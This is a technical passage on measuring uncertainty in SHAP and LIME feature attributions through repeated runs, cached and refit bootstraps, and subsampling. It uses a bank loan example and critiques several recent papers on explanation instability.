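*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison so far of the two kinds of chance. "Explanation multiplicity" means that one method gives substantially different explanations of the same case when someone reruns the same pipeline. One seed controls training and model selection, and another controls which background rows the explainer gets. The paper varies one seed at a time, with five runs for each, and compares all ten pairs of runs in each set for every test case.

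The experiments used two large datasets, ACS Income (45,960 rows) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000), and two small ones, German Credit (988) and Diabetes (392). The models were decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, a standard neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. In the main experiments, the explainer used 100 background rows and at most 1,024 coalitions.

On the small datasets, changing the model seed usually affected the explanations more than changing the explainer seed did. On the large ones, the explainer seed had more effect. This would make sense if plenty of training data makes the models more alike while the explainer still works with 100 rows. But the study compares distances between explanations and does not estimate the two terms of the variance formula. It also reruns training without resampling the training data, so it does not show how the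 reasons would change with different past customers.

For FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background rows and a fixed model, the lists of leading features changed as follows:

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different top-three features | Pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% |

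The attributions themselves changed little. Almost no two lists of attributions were further apart, by ordinary distance, than the study's random benchmark. But when several features have attributions of similar size, a small change can reorder them. The new order hardly matters to someone who reads 0.05 and 0.04 as roughly equal, but it does matter to an applicant who receives only her top three reasons.

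The explainer seed doesn't control the draw of coalitions, a limitation that Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. Their tests with larger background sets help to separate the effect of the coalitions from that of the background rows. The Diabetes data have eight features, so the budget covers every coalition, and disagreement rounded to zero when the explainer used all 313 training rows as background. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions. Even with all 790 training rows as background, the top three features still differed in about 9–13% of pairs for the two neural networks under most ways of choosing the rows. This remaining disagreement probably comes from the draw of coalitions. On Give Me Some Credit, where the budget again covers every coalition, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced disagreement for FT-Transformer from 49% to 19%.

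Choosing the 100 rows more carefully helped less. With "compress then explain", which picks rows that together resemble the full data, the leading feature on Give Me Some Credit still differed in 32% of pairs. Replacing the data with 100 cluster centres made the runs agree much better with each other, so comparing repeated runs alone would have favoured this method, but the runs agreed less with the full-background explanation. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from that explanation in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres, against 6% with random rows.

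Explanations can be inconsistent even when the model is confident in its prediction. Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of confident predictions (probability at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with those of uncertain ones (0.4 to 0.6). Explanations of uncertain predictions were generally less consistent, but those of confident predictions could also vary as much as the random benchmark or more. On Give Me Some Credit, confident predictions had the less consistent explanations for several types of model. The proposed reason is that the attributions in such cases may all be small and close together, but the study doesn't test this directly.

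In one German Credit case, FT-Transformer predicted a 94% probability that an applicant was a bad risk. In one explanation run, the main reasons were the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration. In another run on the same model, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. Over five runs, the attribution for the credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank ranged from first to sixth. This is an extreme example. In the dataset's median case, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

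### TreeSHAP after retraining

TreeSHAP has no coalition noise, so repeated runs give the same attributions if the model and background data stay the same. Suppose the bank's data also include the monthly salary payments into each applicant's account, which are almost a copy of income. Two training runs produce trees that make the same prediction for every customer, but the first tree splits on income and the second on salary payments. For our applicant, TreeSHAP attributes 0.15 to income under the first tree and zero under the second. If each tree is equally likely, the standard deviation of income's attribution is zero within a model and 0.075 between models.

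Both explanations are correct about their own tree. An auditor who ran TreeSHAP a hundred times on the deployed model would get 0.15 every time and could easily take this as strong evidence that income, rather than salary payments, predicts default.

Boosted trees have this problem in practice. Each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones, so an early and nearly arbitrary choice between correlated features affects all the later trees. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) identifies this as an important cause of unstable attributions. Adding trees did not solve the problem, and a single XGBoost model with roughly 15,000 trees had the least reproducible attributions of all the methods tested. The paper proposes training many varied models and averaging their TreeSHAP values. The average better describes what models trained this way would do, but it explains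 the refusal only if the bank also uses the averaged model to make its decisions.

In simulated data, the true features, those that affect the outcome, are known. *RoSHAP* (2026) reports that a single SHAP run ranked only four of them among its top twelve and gave the strongest one an importance of zero or nearly zero. Repeating TreeSHAP over models refitted to bootstrap samples identified the true features more consistently. The single run may still have described the model it explained accurately, since a model can ignore a useful feature if others carry the same information.

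*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two deep neural networks can assign the same label to every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes in each feature, and some explainers use them to compute attributions. A bank that retrains its model therefore has to recompute the explanations, even if every decision stays the same.

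## Bootstrapping the explanation of a fixed model

To answer a question about the deployed model, the bank can leave the training data unchanged and resample only the explainer's sample. This is called a fixed-model bootstrap. The version that takes the least compute is cached resampling, which reuses the model outputs already computed for the explanation.

### Resampling stored rows

For LIME, the procedure has five steps:

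1. Draw the perturbation sample, run the model on every copy, and store one row per copy with its features $z_i$, the model's output $f(x_i)$ and the kernel weight $\pi_i$.
2. Draw $n$ row numbers at random with replacement and take the corresponding rows, each one whole.
3. Fit the weighted regression to these rows, with the same settings as in the original explanation, and keep the coefficients.
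4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ replicates.
5. For each feature, report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of its $B$ coefficients.

Only step 1 calls the model. In step 2, the software can multiply each $\pi_i$ by the number of times row $i$ was drawn, which may be zero, instead of copying rows. This works because a row drawn three times has the same effect on a regression as a single row with triple weight.

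The three entries of a row must be resampled together. If the bank resampled the outputs separately from the features, it would match the scores of heavily indebted copies with copies that have hardly any debt, and the coefficients would scatter around zero. If LIME selects features, step 3 has to repeat the selection, which creates further problems.

For KernelSHAP, a stored row is a coalition and its value $v(S)$. Each value is already an average over the background data, so resampling coalitions leaves out the error from the choice of background rows. If the explainer stores the model's output for each coalition and background row, the bootstrap can include this error. Each replicate resamples the background rows with replacement, uses the same draw for every coalition and recomputes the averages. This takes no new model calls either.

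### Fresh draws under the name of bootstrap

Re-running the explainer repeats step 1 as well, with new copies and new model calls. The standard deviation over many fresh runs measures the sampling error directly, whereas cached resampling estimates it from one sample. Averaging fresh runs also improves the explanation itself, since the average of 20 runs has a standard error about 4.5 times smaller than that of a single run. Cached replicates scatter around the original estimate, so their average has the same error as the original.

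Like Poyiadzi and colleagues, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) call fresh draws a bootstrap. Their paper, *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, uses Break Down, a method that starts from the model's average prediction, sets the features to the explained input's values one at a time and records each change. In their example, a random forest gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96.4% chance of surviving the *Titanic*. If the features are set in the order sex, class, age, his class lowers the probability by 6.6 percentage points and his age raises it by 81.2. If age comes before class, age adds 26.6 points and class adds 48.

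To measure the uncertainty of such explanations, they draw random orders of the features (100 in their example) and compute an explanation for each. They call each order a bootstrap sample. They estimate a feature's Shapley value by its mean contribution and measure the uncertainty by the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the contributions.

Every order is a fresh draw that may need new averages from the model, so this is not resampling. The interquartile range also doesn't measure the error of the mean. In the loan case, income adds 0.10 in one order and 0.20 in the other, so the middle half of the contributions runs from about 0.10 to 0.20 however many orders the bank draws. The standard deviation of a single contribution is 0.05, which gives the mean of 100 contributions a standard error of 0.005. Cached resampling, which repeatedly draws 100 of the stored contributions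 with replacement and takes their mean, would give the same standard error. If the bank worked through both orders, it would get exactly 0.15 with no sampling error, and the interquartile range would still be 0.10.

Gosiewska and Biecek recognise that wide bars come from interactions between features, and the bars are a useful warning that one number per feature leaves something out. But they also say that the bars show the uncertainty of SHAP, and a reader who takes this to mean the error of the Shapley value will often greatly overestimate that error.

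### Comparing cached replicates with fresh runs

The R package *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) already uses cached resampling. It can draw coalitions in batches and, after each batch, bootstrap the coalitions evaluated so far to estimate the standard deviation of every attribution. For each explained case, it divides the largest standard deviation by the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. It stops once the median of this ratio over all cases falls below a threshold. Covert and Lee suggested a threshold of 0.01. In the loan case the gap is 0.10, so the largest standard deviation would have to be below 0.001.

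*shapr* returns the standard deviations in a table alongside the attributions, so Watson's complaint about missing error estimates no longer holds for every popular tool. But the standard deviations cover only the sampling of coalitions. The package also has to estimate each $v(S)$, usually from a statistical model of how the features depend on one another, and the standard deviations don't include errors in that model.

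Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, checked these bootstrap figures against fresh runs. He used *shapr* to explain the predictions of a linear model of life expectancy, fitted to World Health Organization data. He ran it 300 times with new coalitions, treated the standard deviation across runs as the true value, and compared it with the average bootstrap estimate from the same runs. With five features and 16 coalitions per run, the bootstrap estimates were sometimes slightly too large. With 16 features and 402 coalitions, they were too small for most features, most clearly for the calendar year. The test covers only one dataset and a very simple model, and he doesn't explain why the error changed direction. Still, it shows that a bootstrap standard deviation can be roughly right but too small, which is more dangerous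 than being too large if someone uses it to decide when to stop sampling.

One reason the ordinary bootstrap can overestimate the error is that it ignores the finite number of coalitions. An explainer that has evaluated all of them has no sampling error left. In the loan case there are only two coalitions to sample, income alone and debt alone. Once the explainer has evaluated both, income's attribution is exactly 0.15. A resample of two rows contains income twice with probability 1/4, which gives 0.10, and debt twice with probability 1/4, which gives 0.20. The bootstrap therefore gives a standard error of 0.035, although the actual sampling error is zero.

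Survey statisticians have the same problem when they sample a large part of a small population. Aanes proposes a "symmetric bootstrap" for explainers that draw coalitions without replacement. Every evaluated coalition appears in a replicate zero, one or two times, with probabilities

$$\Pr(0)=\Pr(2)=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac{n}{N}\right),\qquad \Pr(1)=\tfrac{n}{N},$$

where $n$ is the number of coalitions drawn and $N$ the number available. (He applies the rule separately to each size of coalition.) If the explainer has drawn 20 of 40, each replicate leaves out five, includes five twice and includes the other ten once. If it has drawn all 40, each appears exactly once, every replicate is identical and the standard error is zero. In the larger study, this bootstrap came very close to the spread over fresh runs. In the smaller one, it was somewhat too low for the largest standard deviations.

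Resampling can also leave too few distinct rows to fit the regression. *Model-free Study of Ordinary Least Squares Linear Regression* (2018) warns of this for row bootstraps in general. In the five-feature study, it happened in about 16 of every 300 symmetric replicates and in 50 of every 300 replicates from an older method. Aanes discarded the older method's failed fits. The problem should hardly ever occur with LIME's 5,000 copies and a few features.

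### Random slopes from an exact function

The textbook explanation for why an estimated regression line varies is noise. Two people with the same income and debt may behave differently, so another sample of people gives another line. A deterministic model has no such noise, because it always returns the same output for the same input, and the error in a line fitted to its outputs needs a different explanation.

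A straight line can serve as a local explanation of the model $f(x)=x^3-x$ at $x=0$. If the explainer queries the points −0.9, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.9, the least-squares line has a slope of −0.30. If it queries −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6 instead, the slope is −0.69. The model's outputs are exact in both cases, but the slopes differ because a straight line can't follow the curve, and the best fit depends on which parts of the curve the points happen to cover. If the model were a straight line, any two distinct points would give the same slope and there would be no sampling error.

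Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, split a regression's response into three parts,

$$Y=\beta^\top X+\eta(X)+\epsilon .$$

The first term is the best linear approximation over the whole population. The nonlinearity $\eta(X)$ is the gap between that approximation and the true average response at $X$, and $\epsilon$ is noise. In the example, $\epsilon$ is zero, so the residuals come entirely from misspecification, but they still create sampling error in the slope because the points are random.

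(LIME's default for tables is slightly different. Two copies in the same bins have identical rows of ones and zeros but different incomes and debts, and so usually different outputs. In the regression this spread counts as noise, although the model is deterministic.)

The classical standard error is generally wrong here. With one feature, its square is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{se}}^2_{\text{classical}}=\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2},$$

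where $\hat\sigma^2$ is, in effect, the average squared residual. A single average is enough if the residuals are equally large everywhere. Misspecification usually produces residuals that are large in some places and small in others, and a large residual has more influence on the slope if its point lies far from the centre. Halbert White's sandwich formula keeps each squared residual with its own point:

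$$\widehat{\mathrm{se}}^2_{\text{sandwich}}=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\, r_i^2}{\left(\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2}.$$

The name comes from the version for several features, in which a matrix built from the residuals stands between two copies of another matrix.

Now let the explainer draw 1,000 points evenly at random from −1 to 1. The best line over this range has a slope of −0.4, which leaves the residual $x^3-0.6x$. On average, $x^2$ is 1/3, the squared residual is 0.02286, and the product of the two is 0.01168. The two standard errors are then

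$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02286}{1000\times 1/3}}\approx 0.0083 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.01168}{1000\times 1/9}}\approx 0.0103 .$$

The residual reaches a magnitude of 0.4 at the ends of the range but never exceeds 0.18 in the middle, where the line crosses the curve. Points at the ends also have the most leverage over the slope, so the classical figure is too small. A classical 95% interval would contain −0.4 only about 89% of the time.

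Resampling whole rows also gives about 0.0103. Each resample is a new draw of points with their exact outputs, so some resamples have more points near the ends and others have fewer, just as fresh samples would. Bootstrap samples can also have more rows than the original data. Buja and colleagues prove that as the size of each bootstrap sample grows without limit, the variance of the bootstrap slopes, rescaled for that size, converges to the sandwich formula's estimate. Both methods remain valid in large samples even if there is no noise. The sandwich formula has no simulation error, but the bootstrap can produce asymmetric intervals.

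The residual bootstrap, another common method, fails here. It keeps the points where they are, assigns them residuals drawn with replacement and refits the line. It can move a residual of 0.4 from the end of the range to the middle, where the curve never lies that far from the line, so it reproduces the classical figure of 0.0083. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) advises against it because an analyst can't treat the positions of the points as fixed under misspecification.

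The gap between the formulas can be larger than in this example and can have either sign. Buja and colleagues regressed homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six tract characteristics. For the percentage of industrial buildings, the classical standard error was 0.32, while the row bootstrap gave 0.58 and the sandwich formula 0.59. For median income, the classical standard error was too large, at 0.19 against 0.11 for the other two. The bootstrap and the sandwich formula agreed to within 6% for all the coefficients. The data are noisy, so misspecification isn't the only cause of the discrepancy with the classical errors, but it's reassuring that two quite different calculations agree on real data.

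The statistician David Freedman questioned why anyone should care about the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter. This objection is serious for explanations. At the explained input, $x=0$, the curve has a slope of −1, but the 95% interval from the row bootstrap runs from about −0.42 to −0.38 and misses that slope by almost 60 standard errors.

Buja and colleagues reply that the parameter isn't wrong but needs a different interpretation. The least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of points,

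$$\hat\beta=\sum_{i<k} w_{ik}\,\frac{y_i-y_k}{x_i-x_k},\qquad w_{ik}\propto (x_i-x_k)^2 .$$

The pair −0.1 and 0.1 has a slope of −0.99, close to the slope at the explained input. The pair −1 and 1 has a slope of zero and a hundred times the weight. So −0.4 is a legitimate summary of how the output changes with $x$ across the range, though pairs that lie far apart dominate it. The interval is valid for that summary. An applicant who wants to know how a slightly smaller debt would change the output needs the slope near her own input, which a narrower window would estimate more closely.

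### Explanations from a stored dataset

Sometimes re-running the explainer isn't possible. An outside auditor might have the bank's records of past applications and their scores but no access to the model. Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023) address this case in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, working from a fixed dataset of inputs and model outputs. They expect the approach to be useful also where queries are expensive, where privacy or security rules restrict access, or where a device must produce explanations immediately.

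Their method picks the $m$ stored points closest to the explained input and fits a polynomial of degree $k$, with interaction terms, to the outputs at those points. They argue that LIME can use a linear surrogate because it can place its perturbed copies close to the explained input, but a fixed dataset may have few points nearby, so the surrogate has to be more flexible. The attribution of a numerical feature is the derivative of the polynomial at the explained input, or the change in the polynomial's value when the feature moves from one step below the input to one step above. For a categorical feature, the attribution is the change in the polynomial's value from a baseline category to the actual one. The method picks points so that these two categories are equally common in the neighborhood, which gives it enough cases of each to compare.

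The intervals come from repeating the fit on subsamples, each containing a fraction $c$ of the $m$ neighbors, and taking percentiles of the resulting attributions. Because the stored inputs are real cases, these intervals can widen when two features are strongly correlated, as Watson expected of standard errors.

Ahn and colleagues call the procedure a bootstrap, but they appear to draw without replacement. They don't say so outright. They do write each subsample as a subset of the neighborhood, require it to be smaller than the neighborhood, and explain that a larger $c$ narrows the intervals because the subsamples overlap more. This affects how to read the widths. The variance of a mean of $cm$ points drawn without replacement from $m$, around the mean of all $m$, is

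$$\frac{\sigma^2}{cm}(1-c)=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\cdot\frac{1-c}{c}.$$

The true sampling variance of the full mean is $\sigma^2/m$, so the spread of the subsamples is $\sqrt{(1-c)/c}$ times the standard error. The same holds approximately for regression coefficients, provided the subsamples are large enough. For the slope of −0.4 above, with a standard error of 0.0103, the factor has these effects:

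| Fraction $c$ | Spread as a share of the standard error | Spread of the slope | Coverage rate of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.53 | 0.0157 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.0103 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.0067 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.0034 | 49% |

At $c=0.9$, the subsamples share so many points that their results can hardly differ. Dividing the spread by the shrinkage factor would correct for this, but the published algorithm uses the percentiles uncorrected.

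Ahn and colleagues use the term "uncertainty intervals" rather than "confidence intervals" because the surrogate is misspecified, so they can't expect a nominal 95% interval to cover the model's true gradient at the explained input 95% of the time. A polynomial fitted to a neighborhood can miss that gradient systematically. Misspecification alone would not prevent nominal coverage if the target were the slope of the best-fitting line, which a row bootstrap can cover at close to the nominal rate. The subsample fraction is another reason for caution, though they don't mention it.

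They therefore judge the intervals by the trade-off between width and coverage rate, in a simulation where the true gradient is known. The model is

$$S(x_1,x_2,a,b)=\sin(a x_1)\cos(b x_2)\tan\!\left(\frac{1}{1+(x_1-x_2)^2}\right),$$

with $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −5 and 5, and with $a$ and $b$ as categorical features that can be 1, 2 or 3. The paper describes this function as undefined in places and infinite in the limit, to make the test look like a difficult real model. In fact the argument of the tangent never exceeds 1, so the function is smooth in $x_1$ and $x_2$ and stays between about −1.56 and 1.56. It does oscillate, and it changes a lot with $a$ and $b$, so fitting it from sparse points is still hard.

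In one example, they fitted a degree-4 polynomial to the nearest 66 of 2,000 points and drew 500 subsamples of 59 points each. The subsample intervals contained the true importance of all four features. The classical intervals at the same nominal level were too narrow for every feature except $x_1$.

In their main comparison, Ahn and colleagues estimated the derivative with respect to $x_1$ and recorded the average interval width and coverage rate for every combination of four polynomial degrees (1 to 4), four neighborhood sizes (32 to 256) and four fractions (0.3 to 0.9). At low coverage rates, the classical and subsample intervals needed about the same width. From a coverage rate of around 0.8, the classical intervals grew wider with little gain, while the subsample intervals kept improving. BayesLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, also could not exceed 0.8 without impractically wide intervals.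 Ahn and colleagues adapted it to the fixed dataset and let it fit higher-degree polynomials, but they caution that its designers assumed unlimited access to the model.

The paper gives two reasons for the subsample intervals' advantage over the classical ones. The subsample intervals don't have to be centred on the estimate. The classical intervals also come out too narrow, because high coverage requires a flexible polynomial in a moderately small neighborhood, which leaves few spare points for estimating the size of the residuals.

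The second reason may partly reflect the formula for the classical intervals, which estimates the residual variance by dividing by $m-d-1$, where $d$ is the number of features. The correct divisor subtracts the number of coefficients, and a polynomial of degree 4 has 15 of them for $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone, before the categorical features add more. As printed, the formula therefore makes the classical intervals too narrow, most of all for flexible polynomials in small neighborhoods, where coverage should have been highest. The subsample intervals could also be adjusted through $c$. Changing it from 0.9 to 0.3 should widen them by a factor of more than four, while the listed settings don't include different confidence levels for the classical intervals. The simulation shows that subsampling can reach high coverage rates without model access, but it is weaker evidence that classical intervals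 can't reach them.

Ahn and colleagues suggest that users choose settings that give the average interval width they want, since nearly all combinations in their simulation lay on the same curve of width against coverage. But an auditor who chooses the width can no longer use it to judge the size of the error. Without the true gradient, she also can't determine where her settings fall on the curve. A larger neighborhood also narrows the intervals, even when the polynomial fits the model worse.

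They also applied the method to real data, where the true attributions are unknown, so the coverage rate can't be checked. For a random forest trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, prior offences and sex had high average importance with wide intervals, while race had fairly high importance with intervals of moderate width. For a random forest trained on German Credit, unemployment and loans at other banks had high importance and narrow intervals. The widths aren't comparable between the two datasets, because the fraction $c$ was 0.667 for COMPAS and 0.9 for German Credit. By the formula above, the raw spread is about 71% of the standard error for COMPAS and 33% for German Credit.

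The third experiment used polynomials of degree 2, fitted to subsamples of 135 points, to explain a neural network that classifies emails as spam from 57 features. With all the interaction terms in the published algorithm, such a polynomial has 1,711 coefficients. Least squares can't determine that many from 135 points, because infinitely many polynomials fit them equally well. Regularisation, such as LIME's ridge penalty, would select one. The paper allows for regularisation but doesn't mention it for this experiment. Without knowing how the software selected a polynomial, a reader can't tell whether the widths for words such as "money" and "credit" reflect the stored emails or the selection method.

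## Bootstrapping the training data and refitting the model

A fixed-model bootstrap can't tell the bank whether a different set of past customers would have produced a model with other reasons for the same refusal. To find out, the bank has to resample its training data and train again. This is the refit bootstrap:

1. Draw $n$ rows with replacement from the $n$ training rows, keeping each customer's features and outcome together.
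2. Train a new model on these rows, in the same way as the deployed model.
3. Explain the applicant's prediction under the new model, with the same explainer settings and background data.
4. Repeat until there are $B$ models, each with its own attributions for her.
5. For each feature, report the distribution of the $B$ attributions, for example its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

With TreeSHAP and fixed background rows, the whole spread comes from retraining. An explainer that samples coalitions or perturbed copies adds its own noise.

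### Choices before the first refit

Most banks would choose hyperparameters, such as the depth of the trees, by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on validation data. A different sample of customers might have led to a different choice, so a full refit bootstrap repeats the search for every replicate. Reusing the original hyperparameters takes less computing but leaves out this source of variation.

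Repeating the search on a resample can favour settings that overfit. If the bootstrap draws a customer twice, she can land in both the training part and the validation part, and a model that memorises her then looks accurate. The bank can avoid this by splitting the original customers first and resampling within each part.

The spread reflects only the choice of customers if the random seeds are fixed, but also includes chance during training if they change with each refit. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* crossed seven datasets with seven model seeds in a simulation with strongly correlated features, and measured each feature's importance over the whole dataset. For the common practice of keeping the best of 30 hyperparameter settings, the model seed accounted for 40.6% of the variance and the data for 37.6%, with the rest due to interaction and noise. The seed affected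 both the selection of the model and its training, so a bank that fixed the seed for both would have missed a source of variation about as large as the data.

An existing customer who asks about her credit score may be in the training data, unlike a new applicant. If she is, she will appear in about 63% of the resamples, and the models fitted to those will have been trained on her own repayment record. The first-mover study explains only held-out rows, because attributions on training rows can exaggerate features that the model has memorised. The bank could remove the customer's row before resampling, or use only the models whose resamples omit her. Either way, the replicates describe models fitted without her row, whereas the deployed model was fitted with it.

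Some refits may also reverse the decision. Suppose 160 of 200 refitted models predict refusal for the applicant and 40 predict approval. The attributions from those 40 explain an approval, so pooling all 200 gives an interval that mixes explanations of two different outcomes. It is clearer to report that 20% of the models predict approval and to summarise the attributions from the other 160 separately.

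### RoSHAP

*RoSHAP*, from May 2026, ranks features using the refit bootstrap. In each replicate, it trains a model on a resample, computes SHAP values only for the out-of-bag rows (the rows the resample left out), and sums the absolute values for each feature. A smoothed histogram of each feature's totals across replicates shows how its importance varies over refits.

Tree models often give a feature an attribution of exactly zero, because no tree uses it in a way that affects that input. *RoSHAP* therefore describes the attribution $T_{ij}$ of feature $j$ for row $i$ as a mixture:

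$$T_{ij} \sim w_{ij}\,\delta_0 + (1-w_{ij})\,G_{ij}.$$

With probability $w_{ij}$ the attribution is exactly zero, which the point mass $\delta_0$ represents. Otherwise it comes from the distribution $G_{ij}$ of non-zero values.

This is also useful for a single applicant. In the earlier example of income and salary payments, the bank would do better to report that income has no influence in half of the models and an attribution of 0.15 in the rest, because the mean attribution of 0.075 describes neither group.

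The ranking itself uses the feature's totals over the dataset:

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of replicates in which the total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the non-zero totals and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all of them. The fraction is the median multiplied by a signal-to-noise ratio, $m_j/s_j$. A feature with a median of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 8, the same as a feature with a median of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The score is a rule for ranking and does not give a margin of error for any attribution.

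The simulation had 600 rows, 1,000 features and two classes. Only ten features, the true signals, had different averages in the two classes. The difference was largest for $x_1$ and fell in even steps to $x_{10}$. *RoSHAP* compared 1,000 replicates, 10 replicates and a single XGBoost model with an ordinary split into training and test data:

| True signal | Rank, 1,000 replicates | Replicates with zero total | Rank, 10 replicates | Rank, single run |
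|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0% | 2 | 669 |
| $x_2$ | 4 | 0% | 3 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| $x_4$ | 3 | 0% | 1 | 3 |
| $x_5$ | 6 | 0.4% | 6 | 12 |
| $x_6$ | 5 | 0.2% | 5 | 2 |
| $x_7$ | 9 | 7.2% | 7 | 333 |
| $x_8$ | 53 | 27.6% | 317 | 387 |
| $x_9$ | 85 | 37.0% | 95 | 670 |
| $x_{10}$ | 12 | 11.0% | 10 | 31 |

Both bootstraps placed eight true signals in the top twelve. The paper's text credits the single run with four, but its table shows five.

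The comparison with the single run is less convincing than it looks, because the single-run SHAP values may come from a different fit or from a very unusual one. The single run gave $x_1$ an importance of zero to two decimal places, although $x_1$ had a non-zero total in all 1,000 refits. LIME also ranked $x_1$ second and XGBoost's own importance measure ranked it fifth, which neither could do if the model had ignored it. A fairer test would repeat the single run many times and count how often it finds the signals.

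The weakest signal, $x_{10}$, also came out well ahead of the stronger $x_8$ and $x_9$, even with 1,000 replicates. This is probably because $x_{10}$ happened to separate the classes better in these 600 rows. Every replicate draws from the same rows, so more refits can't correct this.

Ten replicates were enough to find the same eight signals, but not to measure them precisely. The score of $x_4$ was 780 with ten replicates and 339 with 1,000. Even if the totals are normally distributed, a standard deviation calculated from ten values has a typical error of about 24%. Ten values are also too few to locate the 2.5th percentile.

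### From the whole dataset to one person

*RoSHAP* justifies using few replicates with a theorem. If a feature's absolute attributions are independent across rows and no small group of rows dominates, their total approaches a normal distribution as the number of rows grows. The mean and standard deviation would then fully describe that distribution.

This implies nothing about the distribution of one applicant's attribution, which is a single term of the sum, so its variation does not average out. In the example, the distribution of the attribution to income consists of two separate points, no matter how many other customers the bank has.

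The independence assumption is also doubtful for the total. All the rows in a replicate share one refitted model, so if that model doesn't use income, every customer's attribution for income is zero. Suppose 600 rows each have an attribution of either 0.15 or zero, with equal probability. The mean total is 45, and its standard deviation is 1.8 if the rows are independent but 45 if they all depend on whether the shared model uses income. In the second case the total is either 90 or zero, and adding rows would not bring its distribution closer to normal because it would still have only two possible values.

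The simulated totals looked roughly normal for $x_1$ and $x_3$ and slightly skewed for $x_7$, so the normal approximation can work in practice. The score also takes its standard deviation from the replicates, so it includes the dependence that comes from sharing a model within each refit. The theoretical argument for using few replicates is weaker. For a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients, *RoSHAP* reports that a few patients dominate the variance, and it relies on the smoothed histogram instead of the normal approximation.

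Out-of-bag attributions raise another problem for an individual. A given training row is out of bag in about 36.8% of resamples, so after ten replicates it has 3.7 attributions on average. The chance that it has none is

$$0.632^{10} \approx 0.010.$$

A training row gets an attribution only when the resample leaves it out, so with ten replicates about 7% of rows have fewer than two attributions, too few for a standard deviation. *RoSHAP* argues that ten replicates cover the data well because nearly every row is drawn into training at least once, but a row gets no attribution from the refits it helps train. The bank would need about 2,700 refits to get 1,000 attributions for one training customer. It would need only 1,000 for a new applicant, who gets an attribution from every refit.

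In its clearest example for a single input, *RoSHAP* refits an image classifier 50 times. Most of the refitted models recognised one photograph of a ship correctly. In one of them, the patch with the largest SHAP value was on the water, while in another the largest values were on the ship's body. The combined map puts most of the weight on the ship. This is reassuring about the training procedure, but the map would misdescribe the model that relied on the water.

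### How correlated features exchange credit

In medicine, refitting a model can change both a prediction and the explanation for it. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained 200 small neural networks on bootstrap samples from each of several datasets, including the Framingham data on heart disease (4,434 people, six features). They computed SHAP values for twenty such networks. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one network but ranked at the bottom in some others.

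Some of this variation in the explanations comes from changes in the predictions themselves, because SHAP values have to change when the prediction does. On the Framingham data, the predictions of a network trained once in the usual way differed from the median predictions of the bootstrap networks by an average of 8.8 percentage points of risk.

Matijevic and Yau propose training one network with a penalty for departing from the bootstrap networks' predictions. This reduced the average difference to 5.7 points without a substantial loss of accuracy. They argue that a single stable network is easier to interpret than an ensemble whose members use the features differently. On the Framingham data, the stable network's SHAP values correlated strongly with those of the ordinary network (0.923 according to the results section, 0.965 according to the abstract). But the penalty applies to predictions,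 not attributions. They didn't retrain the stable network on new resamples to see whether its attributions would stay the same, so the one set of attributions it gives may still be arbitrary.

For boosted trees, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* hypothesises that the mechanism lies in the residuals, the errors that each new tree fits. If the first tree happened to split on income rather than salary payments, the residuals would then slightly favour income, later trees would choose it again, and the small advantage would grow.

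The paper illustrates this with a simplified form of boosting that fits one feature at a time by linear regression. Let $A$ and $B$ have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let the outcome be $A$ plus noise. The first step fits $A$ and removes a fraction $\eta$ of its effect, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The gain from using each feature next is proportional to

$$(1-\eta)^2 \text{ for } A \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho^2(1-\eta)^2 \text{ for } B.$$

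With $\rho = 0.9$, the gain is 1.23 times as large for $A$, so the second step chooses $A$ again. The gains before the first step, 1 and $\rho^2$, had the same ratio, so this doesn't show that going first gave $A$ an advantage. $A$ has the larger gain in both steps because the outcome depends on $A$ alone.

If the outcome depends equally on both features, the simplified method corrects itself. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, fitting $A$ reduces $A$'s covariance with the residual from 0.95 to 0.855 but $B$'s only to 0.8645, so the next step chooses $B$. The paper acknowledges that the two features alternate in this case, and attributes one feature's lasting advantage in XGBoost to threshold splits, deeper trees and the random choice of features available to each tree.

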